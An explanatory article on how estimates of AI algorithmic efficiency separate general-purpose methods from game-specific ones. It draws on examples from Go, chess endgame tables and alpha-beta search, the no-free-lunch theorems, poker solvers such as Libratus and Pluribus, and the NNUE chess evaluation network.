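# Game-specific tricks and general-purpose methods in estimates of AI algorithmic progress

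## What an algorithmic efficiency estimate measures

Training an AI system takes computation, which researchers usually call compute and count in arithmetic operations. A developer who wants a stronger system can buy more compute or find a method that uses it more efficiently. Researchers call improvements in these methods algorithmic progress, and they have tried to measure it for over a decade.

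Games have supplied some of the data for these estimates. The rules of chess and Go stay the same for decades, every game ends in a clear result, and training a program to a given strength now takes far less compute. Some of that reduction came from methods that contain knowledge of a single game, such as a Go program's built-in test for stones open to capture, and some came from methods that researchers now use on many problems, such as training a program on games against itself. Anyone estimating the efficiency of AI in general has to decide how much of the reduction in Go reflects progress that applies beyond Go.

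### Algorithmic gain and effective compute

The algorithmic gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance:

$$G = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose a program needs 100 units of compute to reach the strength of a good club player. Two years later, a redesigned program reaches the same strength with 25 units. The efficiency gain is G = 100 / 25 = 4. Efficiency has doubled twice in two years, so the doubling time is one year.

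An algorithmic efficiency estimate holds performance fixed and measures how much less compute is needed to reach it. Most research papers report higher scores instead, but Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that scores come in units that can't be compared with one another (accuracy, translation quality, game ratings) and that equal steps on one scale can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is a bigger achievement than raising it from 89% to 94%. Compute gives all these results a common unit. For an image classifier, the fixed level might be a certain accuracy. For a language model, it might be the pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. OpenAI, where Hernandez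 and Brown did this research, defines algorithmic efficiency as "reducing the compute needed to train a specific capability", so a gain always applies to a particular task at a particular level of performance.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the accumulated algorithmic gain. If the gain G is 4, a developer with 300 units of compute can train a program that would have taken 1,200 units under the old method, so the effective compute is 1,200. OpenAI compares the adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation. Ten times more physical compute combined with a fourfold gain makes effective compute forty times larger. Hernandez and Brown applied the same calculation to the largest training runs from 2012 to 2018, in a passage they call more speculative than the rest of their paper.

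A single value of G fully describes the difference between two methods only if the gain is the same at every level of performance. On a plot of performance against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the new method's curve would then be the old one shifted to the left. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, warns that the curves may not be parallel. In the invented example, a master-strength program might take 1,000 units with the old method and 100 with the new, a gain of 10, while the gain at club level is only 4. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the matching condition for money spent on running AI agents, which is that one efficiency factor is enough if each new generation cuts the cost of every score by the same multiple. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains from real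 language-model methods can be far from constant. One can also fix the budget and record how much performance rises; *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress both ways.

G counts the compute used in the final training run but not in the failed experiments that led up to it. It also usually can't be calculated when a program reaches some level for the first time, because there is no C_old to divide by when the older method would have needed too much compute to reach that level. Hernandez and Brown suspect that the largest efficiency gains lie in these cases. They give the example of Go, where scaling up DQN, an earlier method for learning games, to the strength of DeepMind's AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute, or more.

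### How a game program learns, and how researchers rate it

Many modern board-game programs follow the pattern of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied to chess, shogi and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and a single number that estimates the game's outcome. A tree search then explores continuations from that position. It mostly explores moves that the network rates highly, but also tries some it has rarely visited, and it averages the network's estimates over the positions it reaches. The moves it visits most are usually better choices than the network's first guesses.

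In self-play, the program generates training data by playing both sides of a game, choosing every move by search. The rules determine who won. Training then moves the network's estimates towards the actual results and its move probabilities towards those produced by the search. The improved network guides the next round of games, and the cycle repeats. The first games are played at random.

Most of the compute in such a system goes into producing the games, so a method saves compute if it lets the program learn from fewer games or search less before each move. A better way of dividing search effort could do that in any board game, while an extra input that marks capturable stones could do it only in Go. Both appear in an efficiency estimate as a reduction in compute.

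Programs also use compute when they play, and training compute and playing compute can partly substitute for each other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. With each tenfold increase in training compute, a program needed about fifteen times less compute during play to reach the same strength. A fair measurement of G therefore gives the old and new programs the same amount of compute during play.

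In games, the fixed level of performance is usually an Elo rating. Elo is a scale on which the difference between two players predicts their expected score, with a draw counted as half a win:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A rating lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 200 points predicts 76%. Ratings have meaning only relative to the pool of players that produced them. They also rely on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so they would be useless in rock-paper-scissors, where that is false.

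A difference in Elo can be converted into a difference in compute by measuring how Elo rises with compute. On the rising part of the curve, Jones found that ten times the compute added about 500 points in Hex, so a program with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two games in three. At that rate, a new method that adds 300 points with the same compute is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(300/500), or about 4. The rate is specific to Hex and to one family of programs, though *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites later research that found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. It also doesn't apply near perfect play, where the curve flattens and extra compute adds no Elo.

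Researchers use ablation to test how much a component contributes to a program. They remove the component, retrain the program and measure how much worse it performs. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) did this with the Go program KataGo and reported each result both as an Elo rating and as a factor of training time. The factors from separate ablations need not multiply to the total gain, because the components' effects can overlap.

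### One measurement, two factors

Suppose a team cuts the cost of training a board-game program to a fixed rating from 1,200 units to 100. The gain is 12. Some of it may come from general-purpose methods, which can be applied to many problems without being rewritten for each, and some from game-specific methods, which contain knowledge of this game's rules, structure or strategy. In the simplest form of the bookkeeping, the two parts multiply:

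$$G_{\text{task}} = G_{\text{general}} \times G_{\text{specific}}$$

The measurement gives only the left-hand side of the equation. The two factors on the right are unknown, and any pair whose product is 12 fits. The table shows what three such pairs would each mean for a different task, a translation system that also takes 1,200 units to train. It assumes that the general part carries over in full and the specific part does not carry over at all.

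| What the team did | General × specific | Gain in the game | New cost of the translation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a better training procedure for any network | 12 × 1 | 12 | 100 units |
| Found a more modest procedure and added features of the board | 4 × 3 | 12 | 300 units |
| Added only knowledge of this game | 1 × 12 | 12 | 1,200 units |

In every row, the compute recorded for the game falls from 1,200 units to 100. The compute needed for translation falls by a factor of twelve in the first row but does not fall in the last.

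More evidence can narrow this down. If the team removes the board features and the compute needed to reach the same rating rises from 100 units to 300, the specific factor is 3 and a factor of 4 remains. That factor of 4 was still measured only on the game. The methods behind it may be general in design but improve efficiency in translation by a factor of only 1.5, or not at all, and only an experiment on translation can show which. Hernandez and Brown raise this doubt about their own results on image recognition. They attribute most of the improvement to techniques they describe as relatively task-agnostic, but say these might bring only small gains on certain reasoning tasks. G_general therefore has no definite value until someone specifies the other tasks.

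Hernandez and Brown write that algorithmic progress "has a domain specific component". They could not tell how well their figure represented AI as a whole, or whether general or domain-specific gains would drive any long-run trend.

Forecasters still have a practical reason to use game results. According to the Epoch AI essay, language model developers often do not disclose training compute, and models reach top scores on benchmarks too quickly to leave a long record. The essay's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. A game offers a stable scale, and training takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat the whole run. Jones, for example, trained each Hex program on a single graphics card.

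The figure from the game causes problems when forecasters use it to model something else. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts the length of task that AI agents can complete, Y, using Y = F(AC), where C is training compute and A is a single algorithmic multiplier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise models capability using the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Neither formula has a separate term for gains limited to one domain, so a forecaster who takes A from a game counts all of G_task as general.

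The error compounds when a forecaster extends the trend. Suppose the twelvefold gain took two years and the forecast covers the next six. If the whole gain was general (12 × 1), the trend implies that general efficiency will rise by a factor of 12³, or 1,728. If only a fourfold gain was general (4 × 3), it implies a factor of 64, and if the whole gain was game-specific (1 × 12), it implies no rise at all.

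The same range of readings matters to regulators who set rules by training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a limit on the size of training runs must fall as methods improve, because developers can reach the same dangerous capability with less compute. Under the first reading of the invented result, the limit would have to fall to a twelfth of its value every two years, while under the last, the game program's lower compute use would be no reason to change it.

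## Four things "game-specific" can mean

A researcher who calls a method game-specific may mean that it contains knowledge of one game, that it could not run on anything else, that it brings no benefit elsewhere, or that nobody outside the game uses it. Some of these claims can be true of a method while others are false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Reading a method's design is usually enough to tell whether it contains knowledge of one game. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that came before AlphaZero, learned Go entirely from self-play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues listed everything that someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game. The list includes the rules of Go, a scoring method, the arrangement of the input as a 19 × 19 image, and the facts that the rules stay the same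 when the board is rotated or reflected, or when the colours are swapped (apart from the points White receives for moving second). It does not include self-play or tree search.

Some game-specific content is harder to see. AlphaGo Zero used a convolutional network, a design from image recognition that applies the same small filters at every point of a grid. The design suits Go, though nothing in it refers to the game, because stones capture by the same rule everywhere on the board. Silver and colleagues thought it suited chess less well, because a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

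Applicability is whether the method would run on another problem without a redesign. Go programs long used small patterns of stones to pick out promising moves. In *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games*, Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2022) explain why such code did not carry over to other games. A Go pattern only has to test whether a point on a square grid is empty, black or white, which is no use in a game with several kinds of piece or a board of hexagons. Extending the idea to other games took a research project, in which they rebuilt it for Ludii, a system that holds over 1,000 games, by treating every board as a graph of cells, corners and edges.

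Showing that a method transfers, meaning that it brings a measured benefit in another domain, takes an experiment, while showing that it has been adopted takes only a survey of what people use. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues note that temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards later ones, began in a checkers program and that Monte Carlo tree search began in Go. Very similar algorithms have since worked well in video games, robotics, industrial control and online recommendation. A method's origin in a game is therefore a poor guide to where people will use it. But an efficiency estimate requires the factor by which the method cut compute, and a list of users doesn't give that factor for any of those fields.

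If "game-specific" describes what a method contains and "general-purpose" describes where it applies, a method can be neither. It can contain no knowledge of any one game and still run on only a narrow class of problems.

### A row of numbers for each method

Let g(m, d, s) be the gain from method m in domain d at compute scale s:

$$g(m, d, s) = \frac{s}{C_m(d, s)}$$

Like G, this is the ratio of old to new compute. Here s is the compute needed without the method, and C_m(d, s) is the compute needed once a developer adds it. If g is below 1, the method adds more compute than it saves. If a method can't run at all, a developer leaves it out and g is 1.

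Suppose that the invented team with the 4 × 3 gain was working on Go, and that other researchers then tried its training procedure and its board features elsewhere, at the same scale:

| Method | Go | Chess | Image recognition | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training procedure | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Board features | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The measurement on Go supplies only the first column. Whether the training procedure is general depends on the rest of its row, and there is no sharp point at which a row becomes general. A forecaster who wants a single number has to average the row, using weights w_d (which add up to 1) for how much each domain matters. Gains from successive methods multiply, so the natural average is a geometric one:

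$$\log G_{\text{general}} = \sum_d w_d \log g(m, d, s)$$

The correct average for the training procedure's row depends on how much weight each task gets. The general gain is about 2.1 with equal weights, 1.2 for a forecaster who cares only about image recognition and translation, and 3.5 for one who cares only about the two games.

### Endgame tables

An endgame table for chess lists every position with a few given pieces and records the result under perfect play. To build one, a computer first marks as lost every position in which the player to move is checkmated. It then works backwards, marking a position as won if some move leads to a position marked as lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position marked as won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can mark nothing more, and the remaining positions are draws.

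The finished table contains only information about chess, so it is useless in checkers, and changing one rule of chess could make its entries wrong. The backward calculation needs only a list of positions, the legal moves and the result of each position that ends the game, so it works for any finite game of perfect information that is small enough to compute. Programmers have also built such tables for checkers and nine men's morris.

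This calculation is practical only when few pieces remain on the board. King and queen against king has about 40,000 possible positions, and each additional piece other than a pawn multiplies that number by roughly sixty. The complete tables for seven pieces cover about 424 trillion positions and take up 18.4 terabytes even in a compact format. In principle the same calculation would solve all of chess, but no computer could store the table.

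So the answer depends on whether m stands for the table or for the procedure that built it. A programmer who adds a table to a chess engine and measures the improvement is measuring the effect of the table. For the table, g is 1 everywhere outside chess, even though the backward calculation that built it can be used more broadly.

### Alpha-beta search

Alpha-beta search looks ahead without examining every continuation. Suppose a program has found that one move guarantees it a position worth 5 points. It then considers a second move and finds a reply that would leave it with only 3. The opponent can choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most 3, and the program can reject it without examining the other replies. The final choice is as good as if the program had examined every continuation.

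Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives the arithmetic. If every position offers W moves and the program looks D single moves ahead, a full search examines W^D final positions. With alpha-beta, the smallest possible number is

$$W^{\lceil D/2 \rceil} + W^{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

where the brackets round D/2 up and down. Chess has about 35 moves per position. Some simpler games have fewer than ten, so the last column below assumes eight.

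| Moves ahead | Full search, chess | Alpha-beta at best, chess | Best gain, chess | Best gain, 8 moves per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 | 18 | 4 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 | 613 | 32 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 | 21,438 | 256 |

These figures count positions examined during play, not training compute, but they show how much g can vary with domain and scale. The same algorithm has a gain of 4 in one cell and over 21,000 in another.

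Alpha-beta's best case requires the program to try the best move first at every position. Chess programmers approach it with chess knowledge, for example by trying captures first, starting with captures of the most valuable pieces. With the worst possible ordering, alpha-beta cuts nothing and its gain is 1. The ordering rules also save nothing without alpha-beta, since a full search examines every move whatever the order. Most of the saving therefore requires both, and a researcher who removes either one will attribute nearly all of the saving to the part removed. This means there is no unique way to split the total gain into G_general × G_specific.

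Nothing in the alpha-beta algorithm is specific to chess. Marsland's version leaves the rules and the evaluation of positions to separate functions that the programmer supplies for each game. The algorithm applies to every two-player game of perfect information in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Backgammon needs a modified version to handle the dice, and the algorithm's reasoning fails in poker because some cards are hidden. It doesn't apply to image classification, which has no opponent. AI textbooks routinely taught alpha-beta, but Marsland noted that chess programs remained its major application.

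Even where alpha-beta search applies, another method may do better. Silver and colleagues matched AlphaZero against Stockfish, the leading chess program, which searched 70 million positions a second with alpha-beta. AlphaZero searched 80,000 a second with its network-guided tree search, but it won the match without losing a game and gained more strength than Stockfish from extra thinking time.

### The eight symmetries of a Go board

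The rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, so each position has eight equivalent versions. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight, and during search it picked one at random for the network to evaluate. AlphaZero dropped both steps because its designers wanted one program for Go, chess and shogi, and the last two lack these symmetries, for example because pawns only move forward.

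Endgame tables show that within chess, too, symmetry depends on the rules and the pieces in play as well as the shape of the board. Without pawns, a computer can restrict one king to ten squares and obtain every other placement by rotation or reflection. This works because the tables leave out castling, which would break the symmetry. With even one pawn on the board, only the left-right reflection remains.

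In Go, AlphaZero did not use the symmetries, and it won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The result shows that a program can reach that strength without the symmetries, but it gives no value of g for them because the match is not an ablation, and the programs differed in other ways. Both trained for 700,000 steps, but AlphaZero used 4,096 positions per step and AlphaGo Zero used 2,048. AlphaZero also continually updated the network that generated its games, while AlphaGo Zero replaced its game-playing network only when a new one won more than 55% of test games.

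Developers of image classifiers routinely use the same idea when they add mirrored copies of photographs to the training data. Mirroring a photograph of a cat doesn't change the correct label, but mirroring a "b" turns it into a "d". Adding altered copies that keep the right answer is a general method, but knowing which alterations are allowed is domain knowledge. KataGo's ownership target, which has the network predict who will hold each point of the Go board at the end of the game, similarly combines a general idea with content specific to Go.

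### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) describes a common reading of the No Free Lunch theorems, that they rule out general-purpose methods, which is often followed by advice to concentrate on specific domains.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered a program that searches a finite set of points for a good one. Each point has a value from a finite list, and the program learns a value only by looking at the point. A "problem" f is any assignment of values to points. For any two programs a₁ and a₂, they proved that

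$$\sum_f P(v \mid f, k, a_1) = \sum_f P(v \mid f, k, a_2)$$

where v is the sequence of values that a program has seen after looking at k different points. Summed over all problems, every program sees each sequence equally often. Any score that depends only on those values therefore has the same average for both.

A small example from Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows why. Four points that each hold a 0 or a 1 give 16 possible problems, and a program searches for a 1. It finds its first 1 on the first try in 8 of the problems, on the second in 4, on the third in 2 and on the fourth in 1. The remaining problem contains no 1. No rule for choosing the next untried point can change these counts, because among the problems that match what the program has seen so far, each unseen point holds a 0 as often as a 1.

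If the set is limited to the four problems that contain a single 1, every program still needs 2.5 looks on average. If it is limited further to the two problems in which the 1 is at the first or second point, the programs no longer tie. A program that starts with those two points needs 1.5 looks on average, and one that leaves them until last needs 3.5.

A sharper theorem that Igel and Toussaint discuss explains the difference. If all problems in a class are equally likely, all programs tie if and only if every reshuffling of values among the points gives another problem in the class. In the four-point example, only 31 of the 65,535 possible classes have this property, and the fraction shrinks very quickly as the sets grow. Realistic classes lack it because neighbouring points usually have related values, and any real limit on how sharply neighbours can differ rules out some reshufflings.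 *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that such theorems also fail for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that real problems are surely not a uniform sample of all possible ones, but that this alone doesn't show which algorithm to use. How well an algorithm performs depends on how closely it matches the probability distribution of the problems it is used on. His example is cross-validation, in which a researcher tests several learning algorithms on data held back from training and keeps the best. Over all possible problems, keeping the worst would succeed just as often. According to Wolpert, the preference for keeping the best rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to formalise.

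Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, propose an assumption that could largely serve this purpose, which is that real data are simple. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Fewer than one in 500,000 random bit strings has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets compress far more than that, and neural networks tend to favour simple patterns even before training. To test the idea, the researchers arranged tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays as if they were images and trained vision networks on them. They proved that the networks' accuracy would largely carry over to unseen rows, although the tables had no spatial structure.

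This is good evidence that one kind of network can be applied to very different problems. It is weaker evidence of the kind of transfer that matters for efficiency, because the experiment didn't test whether a vision network learns from such tables with less compute than a method built for them. Wolpert would also object, as he did to earlier work of this type, that a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption about which problems occur. That is true, but it doesn't prevent an efficiency estimate, because researchers can measure g on the problems people actually have without a proof that covers every conceivable problem.

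The theorems also have less to do with compute than their name suggests. Wolpert and Macready counted how many different points a program examines and explicitly excluded running time. A method that performs exactly the same calculation with half the arithmetic has a gain of 2 wherever that calculation is used, and no theorem of this family rules that out. Self-play is another exception. *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, also by Wolpert and Macready, studied training that produces a champion judged by its worst result against any opponent, and found that some algorithms do better than others even averaged over all problems. The reasoning resembles alpha-beta, in that once one reply has shown a strategy to be worse than a known alternative, examining further replies wastes effort.

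Even so, a method is general only over some class of problems, and a forecaster specifies that class through the weights w_d in the average above. Wolpert and Macready also advised great caution in extending results from a few sample problems to others. A forecaster has better grounds for applying a gain from Go to translation if the method exploits something the two tasks share.

### The cases compared

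| Case | Content | Applicability | Transfer | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished endgame table | Entirely one game | That game only | None | Chess engines and players |
| Backward calculation | No single game | Finite perfect-information games small enough to list | Exact results in other small games and endgames | Chess, checkers, nine men's morris |
| Alpha-beta search | None in the algorithm; move ordering adds some | Two-player perfect-information games with opposed interests | Large in such games with good ordering; none in image recognition | Mainly chess, also shogi and other board games |
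| Go's eight symmetries | Geometry and rules of Go | Games with the same symmetries, such as Gomoku | Unknown from AlphaZero's match | AlphaGo Zero used them; AlphaZero did not |
| Adding altered copies of training data | None until someone chooses the alterations | Any task with known symmetries | Varies with the task; can do harm if the symmetry is false | Routine in image recognition |
| Board patterns | Often one game's pieces and grid | Many games, after a redesign | Faster pattern matching strengthened programs in tests on 33 games | Go, chess, Othello and Hex, in separate versions |

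## Methods that stayed within one game

Programmers have built game knowledge into poker programs as groups of similar hands, into chess programs as rules for judging a position, and into Go programs as extra inputs describing the board. Later programs computed or learned much of this knowledge instead. The three games differ in how much of the handmade knowledge was replaced and in the evidence on how much it had helped.

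### Poker: solving a smaller game

In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up, first three together and then two more one at a time. Players bet before any shared cards appear and again after each deal of shared cards, which makes four rounds. On each turn, a player can fold, match the current bet or raise it. In the no-limit version, a raise can be any whole number of dollars up to everything the player has left.

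Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe Libratus, a program that beat four specialist professionals at the two-player game in January 2017. They estimate that the game has about 10^161 decision points. The limit version, which fixes the bet sizes, has about 10^13, and researchers had already solved it almost perfectly. No computer could visit every decision point of the no-limit game even once, so Libratus computed its main strategy for an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that treats similar situations or actions as the same.

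Action abstraction limits the bet sizes a program considers. A bet of $101 hardly differs from a bet of $100, so a program can consider only multiples of $100 and treat $101 as $100. Between $100 and $20,000, that leaves 200 possible bets instead of 19,901. Libratus mostly used simple fractions and multiples of the pot, which its designers chose based on the sizes that the best earlier poker programs bet most often. For some early decisions, an optimisation algorithm with no poker content chose the sizes instead. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) presents Pluribus, the six-player successor, which considered between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision.

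Card abstraction sorts similar hands into groups, called buckets, and applies the same strategy to every hand in a bucket. Hands can be grouped by strength, the chance of beating a random opposing hand. A king-high flush and a queen-high flush win almost equally often, so they can share a bucket. Early in play, strength alone can mislead. Four cards of one suit may have about the same chance of winning as a modest pair, but they will end up as either a flush or very little, while the pair will probably stay a modest pair. Designers therefore also group hands by potential, for example by comparing the range of strengths each could reach once the remaining cards are dealt.

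| Betting round | Distinct hands | Buckets in Libratus's main strategy | Hands per bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | All considered separately | None | 1 |
| Third | 55 million | 2.5 million | 22 |
| Fourth | 2.4 billion | 1.25 million | 1,920 |

The finished buckets are useless outside poker, just as an endgame table is useless outside chess, but many games can use the idea of grouping similar situations. Brown and Sandholm write that Libratus's techniques use no expert domain knowledge and "are not specific to poker". That is fair for the solver and the search, but less so for bet sizes taken from earlier poker programs. In their conclusion, they more cautiously call the techniques "largely domain independent".

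The algorithmic gain from abstraction can't be expressed as a single factor, because the full game was too large to solve and there is no C_old to compare against. The last column of the table gives the reduction in the number of hands, but that reduction doesn't hold performance fixed, because a bucketed strategy is weaker than one that treats every hand separately.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

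Libratus and Pluribus solved their reduced games with counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, a form of self-play. For each action at each decision point, the program keeps a running total called regret, which measures how much better that action would have done than the strategy the program was using. Both programs used a version that samples hands:

1. The program picks one player as the learner and simulates a hand. At first, everyone plays at random.
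2. At each of the learner's decisions, it works out what every other available action would have earned. It can do this because it controls all the players and knows their strategies.
3. It subtracts the average value of the learner's current strategy from the value of each action, and adds the difference to that action's regret.
4. It changes the strategy to favour actions with high regret, makes another player the learner and repeats.

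In the standard form of step 4, the probability of action a is

$$\sigma(a) = \frac{\max(R(a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b), 0)}$$

where R(a) is the action's regret. Suppose a player who chooses at random would lose 3 chips by folding, win 1 by calling and win 2 by raising. The average is 0, so the regrets are −3, 1 and 2. The next time the player reaches this decision, it calls a third of the time, raises two thirds of the time and never folds. If opponents later adapt and raising starts to lose money, its regret falls and the player raises less.

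In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all these strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy. A player who follows it can't lose on average, as long as the players take turns in each position. The proof does not cover six-player poker. Pluribus still won there, by 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that open each hand.)

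CFR contains no poker knowledge and applies generally to games with hidden information. Brown and Sandholm suggest negotiation, pricing and cybersecurity as further uses, but they tested the two programs only on poker, so their results don't show that the approach transfers to those fields.

Some improvements to CFR have estimated speedups. Libratus skipped most of the calculations for actions with very negative regret, which made its solver about three times faster. Pluribus gave later rounds of training more weight to reduce the influence of the random play at the start. After 100 rounds, the first round has a weight of 1 in 5,050 instead of 1 in 100. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, suspect that this weighting made training about three times faster and that changes to the skipping rule contributed another factor of two. If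 the two factors multiply, general changes to the solver made training about six times faster, on top of whatever the buckets saved. These figures are the designers' estimates, not the results of ablations, because luck affects no-limit poker so much that measuring each component would have taken too many resources.

### How poker programs came to need less abstraction

Bucketing makes hands share a strategy even when their best strategies differ, so training on each hand shifts the shared strategy toward what suits that hand. Rounding bets also causes errors, since the right response to a $150 bet may differ considerably from the right response to $100 or $200.

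Libratus reduced both problems by solving part of the game again during play. From the third betting round, or earlier if little enough of the game remained, it computed a new strategy that treated every hand separately. When the opponent made a bet outside the abstraction, it solved that part of the game again with the exact bet included. Between days of the match, it computed responses to the missing bet sizes that its opponents used most in the first betting round.

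A program can't solve the rest of a poker hand in isolation, because the right play depends on which cards the opponent would have at this point. For each set of cards the opponent might hold, Libratus added an imaginary choice between playing on and taking the payoff that the main strategy predicted for those cards. The new strategy had to make playing on less attractive than taking the payoff, so it couldn't do well against some cards by making itself easy to exploit with others.

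Brown and Sandholm tested this on a small poker game in which they could calculate a program's losses to a perfect opponent. A program that rounded unfamiliar bets lost 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while one that solved again instead lost 119. In the full game, they played Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program. Using only its main strategy, which was bucketed, Libratus lost by 8 ± 15 thousandths of a big blind per hand, statistically a tie. With the full solving method, which relied less on buckets, it won by 63 ± 28.

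Pluribus used buckets during play only for future betting rounds. It also stopped its search before the end of the hand, which is much harder in poker than in chess. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player looks one move ahead and assumes the opponent will choose each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors all seem to be worth zero, so the player may decide always to play rock, and the opponent can then win every game with paper. In poker too, a position's value depends on the strategy that led to it. Pluribus allowed for this by letting every player in the search, including itself, choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand. Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping early cut compute and memory by "probably at least five orders of magnitude".

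Carnegie Mellon University, where both programs were developed, reports that Libratus used about 15 million processor-core hours to develop its strategies and Pluribus only 12,400. This roughly 1,200-fold difference is not a measure of algorithmic gain, because the programs played different games, no common rating links them, and the figure for Pluribus covers only its main strategy. Its designers also kept that strategy small enough to fit on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory.

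DeepStack, which a different group developed at about the same time as Libratus, used a neural network to estimate values where its search stopped. A poker position has no single value, so the network's input had to include how likely each player was to hold each hand. Training it meant solving huge numbers of sample situations in advance, which Brown and Sandholm describe as requiring an extremely large amount of computation. DeepStack beat professionals who did not specialise in the two-player game, but its rivals point out that nobody had shown it beating the best earlier programs.

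Researchers then used neural networks to replace more of the handmade structure. Deep CFR (2019) stored regrets in a network instead of a table, so what it learned about one hand could apply to similar hands without anyone defining buckets. ReBeL (2020) trained its value network through self-play and search, much as AlphaZero does, but each position included the probabilities of the players' hidden cards. The same algorithm also learned Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with no cards. ReBeL didn't need handmade card groups, but it still used action abstraction, considering only a limited set of bet sizes.

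### Chess: from handwritten evaluation to NNUE

An alpha-beta chess program stops looking ahead at some depth and needs a score for each position it has reached. For decades, programmers wrote the scoring rules themselves. In the simplest form, the score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

Each f_i measures one feature of the position, and each w_i is its weight. Material usually counts most, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop about 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. King safety adds points for pawns sheltering the king and subtracts points for enemy pieces aimed at the squares around it. Pawn structure subtracts points for weaknesses, such as two pawns of the same colour on one file, and adds them for a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop. If White is a pawn ahead (+1.0) but has a weak pawn structure (−0.3) and an exposed king (−0.9), the position scores −0.2, slightly in Black's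 favour. A good program changes the weights as pieces leave the board, because an exposed king matters less in the endgame. *Chess AI* (2021) describes Stockfish's evaluation up to version 11 as hard-coded from such concepts.

A neural network can capture relationships that such a sum misses, but a conventional network is too slow for alpha-beta search. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the example of a network that takes a tenth of a second per position, which would limit a program to ten positions a second. Stockfish examined 70 million a second in its match with AlphaZero.

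The solution came from shogi (Japanese chess). Shogi programmers had already moved from handwritten weights to learned ones. Nasu (2018) explains in *EUNN* that the leading programs gave a learned weight to each arrangement of a king and two other pieces, and added up the weights. After a move, a program had to adjust the total only for the pieces that had moved. But such a sum can't directly represent an arrangement that helps in one situation but not in another.

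Nasu's network, called NNUE for "efficiently updatable neural network" with the initials reversed, keeps the cheap update. Each input is a yes-or-no fact about one king and one other piece. In chess, an example would be "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on f4". The original shogi network has 125,388 such inputs, but a shogi set has only 38 pieces besides the kings, so very few inputs are on at once. The first layer turns them into a list of 256 numbers by adding up one column of weights for each input that is on. After a move, the program updates the list:

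$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{old}} - \text{columns switched off} + \text{columns switched on}$$

The program keeps one list of first-layer results for each king and passes both lists through three small layers to get the score. When a chess knight moves to an empty square, one input switches off and another switches on, so the program updates each list using two columns of weights instead of recalculating it from up to 30. When a king moves, every input tied to that king changes, and the program has to rebuild that king's list. The first layer holds more than 99.9% of the network's 32 million weights, and only the later layers, which hold the remaining 17,000 or so, require a full recalculation for each position.

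Nasu chose the network's size so that a program would search as many positions per second as it did with the old sum. The 2018 report contains no tests of playing strength.

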